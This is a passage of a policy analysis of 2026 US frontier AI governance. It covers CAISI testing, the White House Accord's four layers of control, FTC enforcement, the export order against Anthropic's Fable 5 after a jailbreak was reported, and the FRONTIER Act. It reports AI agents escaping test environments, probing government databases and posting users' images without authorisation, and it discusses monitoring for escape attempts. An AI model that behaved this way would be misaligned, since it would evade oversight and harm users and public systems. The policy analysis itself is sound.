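Laboratories can order synthetic DNA with a specific sequence from commercial suppliers. Someone who used an AI model to plan a biological weapon might still need to place such an order, so screening orders offers another chance to stop an attack after a model's safeguards have failed, whichever model the attacker used. The plan would require every institution with federal research funding to use suppliers that screen the requested sequences and verify their customers.

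This condition would bind the laboratory rather than the supplier. A university that ordered from a supplier with no screening could lose its grants, so suppliers would have to screen orders to keep universities as customers. The plan also calls for enforcement in place of "voluntary attestation", in which institutions declare that they comply. The plan can't change the terms of a grant, so funding agencies would have to add the requirement. Privately funded laboratories could still buy from any supplier.

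The plan's recommendation on political bias went further toward becoming a binding contract term. It called for the government to buy large language models only from developers who ensure that their systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". On the day the plan came out, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which required this of all federal agencies, as Akin notes. The order gave the White House budget office 120 days to write guidance. Agencies then had to include the requirement in each new contract for a language model. If a vendor breaks that term and doesn't correct the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for the cost of removing the model.

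This supports Liu's view that federal purchasing can make AI rules binding without a new statute. The government could use the same kind of clause to require secure storage of model weights or an outside audit, but it first used one to require political neutrality, which does little to prevent a cyberattack.

The plan would also use federal money to discourage some state laws. Agencies that fund AI projects would consider a state's AI rules when awarding money, and limit funding if those rules might make the funding less effective. The plan includes a promise not to interfere with "prudent laws" that don't unduly restrict innovation, but it doesn't specify which laws qualify. A state that wanted to copy Illinois's mandatory audits would have to consider whether it might lose grants.

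### Testing models before release

The plan gave the job of testing frontier models to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI has renegotiated its August 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On 5 May 2026, it announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, which brought the number of companies to five, not including Meta.

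The agreements let CAISI test a model before its release and study it afterwards. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, so testers can measure what the model could do for someone who stole it or bypassed its safeguards. The agreements also allow tests in classified facilities, which matters for weapons-related testing because officials can't share classified information with company staff who lack clearance.

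By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models not yet released. This shows that developers cooperate, but not whether the results ever delayed a release or changed a model. NIST describes the agreements as supporting "voluntary product improvements", so the developer decides what to do about a worrying result.

A draft order obtained by Politico would have given the government access to the most capable models for 90 days before release. President Trump was due to sign it in late May but delayed after objections from the industry and from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, according to a consultant quoted in PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). On 2 June he signed Executive Order 14409, which shortened the period to 30 days but otherwise seems to differ little from the draft. A commentator quoted in BGR's *Artificial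 Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) calls it "practically the same document".

The order is mainly about cyberattacks. Its aims include protecting government and private computer systems from outside threats and American AI from theft, according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). Work on government systems had to begin within 30 days. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI* (2026) explains that companies can give the government access to new models for 30 days before release so that officials can find and address cyber threats. The developer and the government also agree on which outside partners get early access. For instance, if a model were unusually good at finding flaws in hospital software, the software's makers could fix them before attackers could use the model.

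Officials could finish one round of tests in thirty days, since the EU's code suggests at least 20 business days, or about 28 calendar days, for most evaluations. But the developer would have almost no time to fix a serious problem and let them test again. Ninety days would have been enough for the fix and a second round of tests, but a longer delay would have given developers more reason to stay out of a voluntary scheme.

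The order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing, so officials who found on the last day that a model could help shut down a power grid could only ask the developer to wait. To require a delay, they would need another legal power, such as the export controls the administration used against Anthropic that same month.

The White House completed the framework for these reviews in August but has not published it. The government decides which models the review covers, so a developer outside the discussions can't check whether its model qualifies or what officials will look for. The Center for American Progress's term "licensing regime" doesn't fit the order itself, because a company that declines a review breaks no rule. But a company that wants federal contracts, or fears export controls, may not feel free to decline. The commentator in BGR also mentions a general fear that the voluntary system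 will become mandatory. That fear is harder to dispel while the framework is unpublished, because outsiders can't see what companies have already agreed to.

### The Accord's four layers

By September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed incidents in which their models reached outside systems during tests, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI. Alaska Native News' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* reports that Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and representatives of Microsoft attended the meeting. Neither company signed, though both had signed the 2023 White House commitments.

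The one-page text, quoted in full in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, calls for four layers of control. First, a company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensures that they don't hack or enter other systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team checks that these controls work and that problems get fixed. Third, an independent auditor or evaluator does its own assessment. Fourth, an independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and oversees the fixes.

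Suppose a model in training tries to connect to a server outside its test environment. Monitoring software should detect the attempt and block it. The internal team would check whether anyone received the alarm and acted on it. The auditor might stage similar attempts to see how many the software misses. If the software missed half of them, the board committee would hear about it from someone other than the managers responsible for the software.

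The Accord is narrower than earlier pledges in several ways. The 2023 commitments required companies to protect their model weights and publish their results, and the Seoul commitments required them to withhold models with intolerable risks. None of the Accord's four layers requires any of this. The Accord's main advance is the outside check on a company's controls, since in 2023 the companies promised only that outsiders would help test their models.

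The Accord's wording is also weak. The signatories "believe each company should implement" the four layers. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator for the committee that reviews foreign investments argues that government lawyers would strike out "believe" and "should", because nobody could prove that a company had broken such a promise. The committee's agreements must by law be effective, verifiable and enforceable. The Accord uses "will" only for regular meetings to set standards. This criticism is mostly right, but the negotiator overlooks the end of the document, where the signatories declare that their companies "are committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires it, which would make it hard for a signatory to argue that it had promised nothing.

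The regular meetings also carry a legal risk, because competitors that agree on common standards can face claims that they are restricting competition. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

### The dates agreed in December

The Accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories, and the White House announced several dates. SpaceX represented xAI, which it owns. The table is based on CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

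| Layer | By 31 December 2026 | By 31 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a process for introducing them | Have minimum internal standards in place |
| Internal team | Form the team | |
| External auditor | Hire the auditor | |
| Board committee | | "Aim" to meet and review compliance |

These dates make the Accord easier to check, since each company must have hired an auditor by December 31. But the announced dates don't include a deadline for the auditor's first report or for publishing any findings. The auditor may also start work a month before the company has settled its minimum standards. If the board committee meets in January, it could confirm that the company has a team, an auditor and a set of standards, but it would have little evidence that the controls work. The companies write these standards themselves, as they do with safety frameworks under SB 53,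 so they could meet the January deadline with six different minimums.

A separate report might lead to firmer rules. On 4 October President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and three other officials. Its report on AI's risks and opportunities is due within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027. The Accord states that it may "make sense" to turn the four layers into law over time, but it doesn't commit anyone to doing so.

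### How a broken promise becomes deception

The Accord creates no penalties and gives no agency the job of supervising it, as National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out. As with the 2023 commitments, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can partly fill this gap through the law against deceptive business practices. The agency asks three questions:

- Did the company make a statement, or leave something out, in a way likely to mislead customers?
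- Did customers interpret it reasonably?
- Was it material, meaning likely to affect what customers bought or did?

The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. Suppose a signatory announces that an independent auditor has examined its controls, but the auditor saw only a summary the company wrote. A clinic that chose the company's model partly because of the audit would have relied on a false impression. The FTC could bring a case even if the model had caused no harm.

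The Accord makes it harder for the company to argue that few customers choose a chatbot because of an audit, and that the statement was therefore not material. The Accord's signatories declared that the four layers would give customers and the public confidence in the technology, according to The Tribune. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also wrote that the commitments "should give people more confidence", as The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reports.

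The promise of "robust" controls has the same weakness as the vaguer promises of 2023. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* asks which agency or document would determine whether controls are robust, and whether a favourable audit would protect a company from legal action. The December dates are more precise, but the White House announced them, so a company could argue that it had made no such statement to its own customers. The companies' own announcements, due by 31 December, would give the FTC a firmer basis for a case.

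The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It can obtain an order that makes the company change its conduct, often for 20 years, and then seek fines if the company breaks the order. In 2012 Facebook, now Meta, accepted such an order after the FTC accused it of sharing information it had told users they could keep private. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had broken the order. An FTC order can turn a voluntary promise into a binding obligation, but only for one company at a time, and Facebook's large penalty came seven years after its order. A new developer that had promised nothing would not face this kind of claim.

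Enforcement also depends on the administration's priorities. The Action Plan called for a review of FTC investigations begun under President Biden, to ensure that their legal theories did not "unduly burden AI innovation", and for changes to existing FTC orders that imposed such a burden. The agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is one of the four leaders of the Super Intelligence Force. According to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, he has described the leading developers' safety campaign as a way to shut out competitors. That suspicion gives him a reason to investigate the companies, but not necessarily to hold them to a demanding safety standard.

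### The FTC's 2026 investigation

On 30 September the FTC disclosed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. It was already weeks old, so it did not begin as an attempt to enforce the Accord. AI Central reports that it concerns what the companies disclosed about a series of incidents with AI agents, and how they tried to contain the agents. OpenAI's agents had probed government databases for months and, separately, posted users' images on public websites without the company's knowledge. The FTC reportedly plans to send civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas, and to take testimony from executives at OpenAI and Anthropic and from METR, which examined several of the incidents. AI Central is a commentary site that accuses the large developers of using safety rules against their rivals, so these details need confirmation from the FTC.

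Disclosure and containment failures would probably lead to different legal claims. If a company described its test environment as isolated after learning that agents had escaped from it, the FTC could call the statement deceptive. If containment was poor but the company made no false statement, the FTC would have to argue unfairness. It would need to show that the practice caused, or was likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers, that they could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits did not outweigh it. Posting users' private images would fit this test better than probing a government database, because it harms the users themselves.

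### The case for self-policing

President Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said he was seeing "tremendous self-policing" by the companies. Its supporters, like defenders of California's disclosure law, argue that developers know their models best and that detailed rules quickly become outdated. Under the Accord, a company can change a safeguard as soon as its engineers find a better one, without waiting for a new regulation.

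The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, adds that an audit can find a flaw before it causes harm. Companies can also hire specialised auditors without waiting for a government to license them. After an accident, the audit records would help a court decide whether the company had been reckless or followed the best practice of the time.

These are good reasons to let companies design their own safeguards, but less convincing reasons to let each company decide how strictly an outsider checks them. Homeland Security News Wire points out that the companies also have a strong commercial incentive to keep testing more capable models, and that the Accord does nothing to change it. If an auditor recommended delaying a release while a rival was about to launch its own model, managers could ignore the advice without breaking any law.

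Some of the signatories had asked for more in September. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development and for outside evaluators working inside the companies. OpenAI had dropped its opposition to safety bills in California. AI Central concludes that the Accord falls short of what each signatory had publicly demanded. It overstates the case when it claims that they all had the four layers already, because hiring outsiders to test a model is different from letting them examine a company's controls. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in, they agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

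AI Central also complains, as critics of licensing do, that a law based on the Accord would favour large developers. Legislators could avoid this with a revenue threshold like California's.

### Who decides what counts as an audit

The Accord requires an "independent" auditor but doesn't define independence, specify auditors' qualifications, or explain how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai argues in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. An auditor might have helped design the controls it now judges, or might agree to leave the most serious risks out of its review. Customers who saw only a favourable conclusion could mistake it for an endorsement of the whole system. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026), Wheeler similarly criticises the Accord for leaving companies free to define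 the scope of their own oversight.

Desai's firm sells AI audits and would probably gain from accreditation rules, but the problem she describes is real. She recommends that auditors disclose their business ties to the developer, use defined criteria, explain their methods and submit to independent reviews of their work. They would also need the freedom to report findings the developer disputes. Reports should state what the auditor did and did not examine.

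Under the Accord, a company can choose both its auditor and the standard it is audited against. Financial auditing has stricter rules. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress created a board in 2002 to write standards for the auditors of public companies and inspect their work. The same law barred auditors from selling those clients many kinds of consulting. Public companies still choose and pay their auditors, but they can't choose the standard.

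Writing a standard for frontier AI would be harder, because the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, as Krywko points out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026). Accountants can check a company's records against its bank statements, but AI auditors have no equally reliable way to confirm that a model will behave after release as it did in a test. A standard could still require access to internal records, a minimum set of attacks on the controls, and disclosure of anything the company refused to show.

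Some private bodies have started to develop assessment methods. Desai describes a joint service from the American accountants' institute and AIUC, an AI certification organisation. It combines an established review of a company's security controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. Frequent retesting suits systems that change quickly, but the Accord doesn't require companies to use this or any other service.

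The signatories' regular meetings may eventually produce a common standard, in which case the companies under audit would be writing the rules for their auditors. California laws signed in October 2026 offer an alternative by creating a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring. A signatory could choose an auditor that California has validated, but the Accord does not require it to.

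## The June 2026 export-control order against Anthropic

Under the Accord and the testing agreements, the developer decides whether to release a model. In June 2026 the Commerce Department took that decision away from Anthropic for 18 days by applying export controls to two models the company had just released. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes this as the first known use of such controls on a particular frontier model.

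### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after President Trump signed his order on voluntary reviews. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Anthropic had told the government several times about the planned release of Fable 5 and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

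On 11 June Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. The government spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that at 1 pm officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat that they did not describe.

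Anthropic did not take the two models down, and at 5:21 pm it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The term "foreign person" includes people in the United States who are neither citizens nor permanent residents, so the order also applied to many of Anthropic's own engineers. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and it disabled both models for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 pm.

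On 26 June Lutnick exempted Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports. Anthropic's foreign staff also regained access. Fable 5 remained under export controls, so Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, returned first. This sequence makes sense if the government cared most about who could use the models, because it could vet a short list of organisations but not the general public.

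Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier for Fable 5. The company says the classifier blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests. Researchers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. The president's order four weeks earlier had ruled out mandatory licensing, but *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) quotes a post in which Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model.

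### The letter and its two legal grounds

An is-informed letter is a private notice from the Bureau of Industry and Security that one company needs a licence for a stated item or transaction. It takes effect immediately, and the bureau doesn't have to publish a draft or invite comments first, as Lawfare explains. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the Commerce Department has used these letters fairly regularly to control exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and public rules often follow. The letters typically concern specific customers, but the one to Anthropic covered every foreign person in the world.

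Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but an is-informed letter doesn't require their formal approval, according to S&P Global (2026).

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) analyses. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the bureau require a licence for an item that poses an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia.

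Neither ground fits the order well. Section 744.22 expressly allows the bureau to act by letter, but it concerns the military intelligence services of particular countries, and the order also cut off hospitals in Britain. Section 4817 isn't limited to those countries but may require a slower procedure. Two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick whether he had consulted other agencies and notified the public before treating the models as an emerging technology. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Representative Liccardo's office, describes both steps as legal requirements. If the members are right, Kessler's answer about is-informed letters doesn't settle whether the department complied with section 4817.

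Mayer Brown accepts that the concern about foreign military intelligence has a factual basis, given the models' reported hacking abilities, but finds no precedent for using that concern to justify a worldwide licence requirement.

### Whether using a model is an export

Export law applies fairly naturally to model weights. A developer that sends the weights abroad has exported them. Giving them to a foreign colleague in California is probably a "deemed export", which the law treats as a shipment to that person's home country. A customer who asks Fable 5 a question, however, receives an answer but not the weights, the model's design or its source code.

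The bureau had long treated this kind of remote use as outside its control. In advisory opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Those opinions were still on its website at the end of June 2026. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the bureau also explained in a 2016 rule that potential access alone doesn't count as a "release" of a technology. The Remote Access Security Act, then pending in Congress, would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the bureau didn't already have it.

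The government's best argument may be distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing this. The Harvard essay responds with a comparison to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes recover source code from it, with difficulty, but the regulations don't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. This is a good answer for ordinary customers, whose questions reveal very little about how a model works. It is less convincing for a foreign laboratory that systematically queries the model to copy it, but the department could have aimed a narrower order at such laboratories.

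Another theory, from the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, is that a model's individual answers could be controlled technology if they contain information needed to develop an item that is already controlled. According to the essay, this theory is hard to apply because Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and did not identify any such item.

The order's wording caused further doubt. Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models* reports that Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser now at the Carnegie Endowment, wrote that the letter was "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all". If he is right, Anthropic could legally have kept serving its customers, but it would have risked criminal penalties if a court rejected this disputed reading of an unfamiliar order. A recipient facing that risk can decide to comply immediately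 even when the order's authority is doubtful.

### The abandoned rule on model weights

The Biden administration had taken a more conventional approach. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 restricted access to advanced chips and extended export controls to model weights. The rule would have added weights to the public list of controlled items, so developers could have checked whether a model was covered before sending it abroad. It did not try to control customers' use of a model over the internet.

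In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it "would have stifled American innovation". Harvard Law Review treats the rule as rescinded, while Mayer Brown describes a policy of not enforcing it. Either way, the government had no working control on model weights when it confronted Anthropic a year later. This may be why Lutnick relied on a provision about military intelligence.

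Keeping the rule would not have solved his immediate problem, because Anthropic was selling access to Fable 5, not copies of its weights. A licence requirement for weights helps keep a model out of foreign hands, but it does little to stop a customer from bypassing the safeguards of a model that stays on American servers.

### The government's reasons and the suspicion of targeting

After the order took effect, officials gave reporters differing explanations for it. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser, said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. *How a warning from Amazon* (Nolan, 2026) also cites a Semafor report that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak. The evidence for that suspicion is unknown, and Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access with it. *Trump admin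 blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (Axios, 2026) reports that another official said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security.

These concerns would need different remedies. A better classifier addresses Sacks's complaint, but it doesn't protect a poorly defended government network from someone who steals the model. Kessler later told Congress that the decision was based on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and he named CAISI as the body that does such assessments. His account is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report that CAISI thought highly of even the original safeguards, though CAISI may have reached that view after the order or may have had separate concerns about the model's abilities. The government has not published an assessment that would resolve this.

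Anthropic also disputed the seriousness of the jailbreak. It said that, in its own tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 could find the same software flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if the tests were accurate, the order took little away from attackers, who could have used another model. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). A cautious official might still have seen a minor jailbreak of an unusually capable model as a warning that someone would find a more serious jailbreak.

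The order also came during a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The company had refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models because it feared they would be used in autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Defense Department then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a warning to the Pentagon's contractors, and began to look for other AI suppliers. Just Security dates the designation to February, but *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) dates it to March. Anthropic was fighting the designation in federal courts in Washington and California when the export order arrived. Lawfare considers the designation legally dubious and the export order easier to defend.

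Sacks denied any link between the order and the Pentagon dispute. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, said he could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) describes personality clashes between the two sides. A source familiar with the administration's thinking said that if Anthropic couldn't make its models impossible to jailbreak, the solution might simply be a change of attitude.

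The evidence that the government targeted Anthropic is circumstantial. On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to government-approved partners at the administration's request, so Anthropic was not the only company under pressure. OpenAI agreed, whereas Anthropic had refused a similar request, which could explain why only Anthropic received an order. But a company's willingness to cooperate is a poor measure of its model's safety. Without a published standard for comparing the models, outsiders couldn't tell whether Anthropic received the order because Fable 5 was unusually dangerous or because the administration disliked the company.

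### Speed without a standard

The letter had most of the parts of a binding obligation, but three of them were defective.

| Part | The letter of 12 June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Legal authority | Export-control law, with doubtful power over remote use |
| Duty-holder | Anthropic only |
| Trigger | Not stated |
| Required act | Obtain a licence before giving a foreign person access |
| Supervisor | Commerce Department |
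| Sanction | Criminal and civil penalties |

The order's great advantage was speed. Fable 5 was offline less than five hours after the letter arrived, while California's attorney general would need a court order to make a developer change its practices. The letter also covered access by Anthropic's foreign employees, so a similar order could disrupt work on a model that a developer uses only internally. Most laws and agreements on frontier AI are hard to apply to such models.

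The order made Fable 5 unavailable to Americans only because Anthropic couldn't separate them from foreigners. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American criminal could have kept using the model while a Canadian hospital lost access to it. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to consider whether they need to verify their users' nationality. If developers learn to do so reliably, the next order of this kind won't shut a model down for everyone, and it will do even less to prevent misuse within the United States.

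A more basic problem was that the letter gave developers no way to work out how safe a model had to be. Anthropic argued that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, so recalling a model over a narrow one would stop nearly all new releases if the government applied the same test to everyone. That argument is sound because the letter set no clear standard. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic naturally wanted more procedure after its product was blocked, but clear rules would also help the government, which had to negotiate with one company for more than two weeks and still left other developers unsure what was required.

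Commerce could have given developers clearer rules under existing law. Mayer Brown suggests that the bureau could list the technical characteristics that concern it under 0Y521, a temporary category of controlled items. Developers would then know in advance which models needed a licence, though the bureau would still have to show that remote use is an export.

Much about the withdrawal was also secret. Lutnick's letter of 30 June recorded three commitments by Anthropic: to detect and deal with security risks, to work with the government on standards for releases, and to report malicious activity. The detailed terms of these commitments are not public. Lutnick reserved the right to impose the licence requirement again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. He set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal, as Spencer Fane points out.

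Anthropic's public commitments include giving the government earlier access to models and safeguards, telling it promptly about serious jailbreaks, and providing staff and computing power for joint research. Much of this resembles the voluntary cooperation that developers already offered through CAISI, but Anthropic now has reason to fear another shutdown if the Commerce Department decides it has not cooperated enough. The letter therefore gave voluntary promises some legal force, but left the department to judge whether Anthropic had kept them.

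Members of both parties objected to this way of making policy. At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that private letters to individual companies were replacing transparent rules for everyone. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies instead of giving it more money for enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation meant more national security. The following month, the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Senator Gillibrand's office criticised the department for negotiating the settlement out of public view.

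### The Legion lawsuit

Anthropic did not go to court over the export order, but its customer Legion LegalTech did. On 23 June the American company, which makes legal software and has employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which was "integral to building and operating its platform", according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It argued that the department had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and that a federal ban on restricting "informational materials" protected the model's output.

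Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) confirms the outcome. The firm represented Legion, so its criticism of the order may be biased. No court decided whether remote use of a model is an export, so the government may try the same theory again. It can avoid a ruling by settling quickly, as it did here. A developer preparing a stock market listing, as Anthropic was, has strong reasons to settle before a judge rules.

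### Whether Commerce has used the power again

The Commerce Department does not appear to have reimposed the controls on Fable 5 or Mythos 5. As of late November 2026, the June withdrawal was still the last entry in Digital Policy Alert's timeline of the order, *United States government adopted export control directive*. The timeline doesn't track letters to other developers, which are hard to rule out because the department sends them in confidence. The public learned of the June order because a popular product disappeared overnight. If the department sent a similar letter before a model's release, there would be no such disappearance to alert the public.

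The threat of restrictions may be enough to make companies follow the voluntary process in the president's June order. Kessler told the July hearing that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't. OpenAI had already complied when it restricted GPT-5.6, though it said such government control over access should not become the long-term default.

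## Bills in Congress that would make federal rules mandatory

The order against Anthropic relied on a doubtful reading of export-control law. A statute written for frontier models could specify who may stop a release, what evidence they need, and whether and how the decision can be appealed. Members of Congress proposed several such bills in 2026, but neither chamber had passed one by early December.

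### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It grew out of a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which they had published in June. That draft borrowed heavily from the state laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, with greater duties for larger companies.

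| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million, and at least $1 billion | Also register, publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an outside auditor every year |
| Very large | Over $5 billion, and at least $10 billion | Also have a licensed body assess its safeguards at least every six months |

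A company must exceed both thresholds to move up a tier, so a laboratory that spent $20 billion on research but sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier.

The yearly audit would check whether a developer has followed its framework. A licensed independent verification organization (IVO) would judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. That review would address the main weakness of California's SB 53, which a developer can easily comply with by promising little. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would also set minimum requirements for every framework.

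The IVO's benchmark is hard to apply. A developer's safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model has a one in 10,000 chance each year of contributing to 10,000 deaths. That averages one death a year, which the benefits of faster medical research could easily outweigh. An assessor who gives extra weight to disasters could still conclude that the risk is too high, and the bill doesn't specify which method to use.

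IVOs would have some reason to be strict. The Under Secretary would revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified proved inadequately safeguarded, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. People harmed in a catastrophe could sue an IVO only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury, so the risk of losing its licence would be the main check on a careless IVO.

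The Under Secretary could raise the compute and spending thresholds but not lower them, so Congress would have to pass another law to cover smaller models that became just as dangerous.

The bill sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Unlike SB 53, it counts a loss of control as an incident even if nobody is hurt. The bill doesn't define "loss of control", but *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes it to include any model that breaks out of its test environment. On that reading, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face break-in. The post complains that the government would see a great deal but could act only on very large events.

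That complaint concerns the emergency power, which would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk of harm on SB 53's scale, which is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court in Washington. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, compared with $1 million for most other breaches.

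Under these rules Secretary Lutnick could still have stopped Fable 5 within hours, but he would have had to give his reasons and state the conditions for lifting the order. The summary also says that federal officials could use only the emergency power to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That limit might not prevent another letter like his, because he cited a different danger, diversion to foreign military intelligence.

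The new office may struggle to do its work. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists the office's many tasks, including licensing IVOs, writing rules and reviewing incident reports. The bill's fees would fund only the register of developers. If the bill became law in January 2027 and Commerce took the full 180 days to write the licensing rules, the largest developers might not need an IVO until mid-2028 or later.

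### Other proposals for blocking a model

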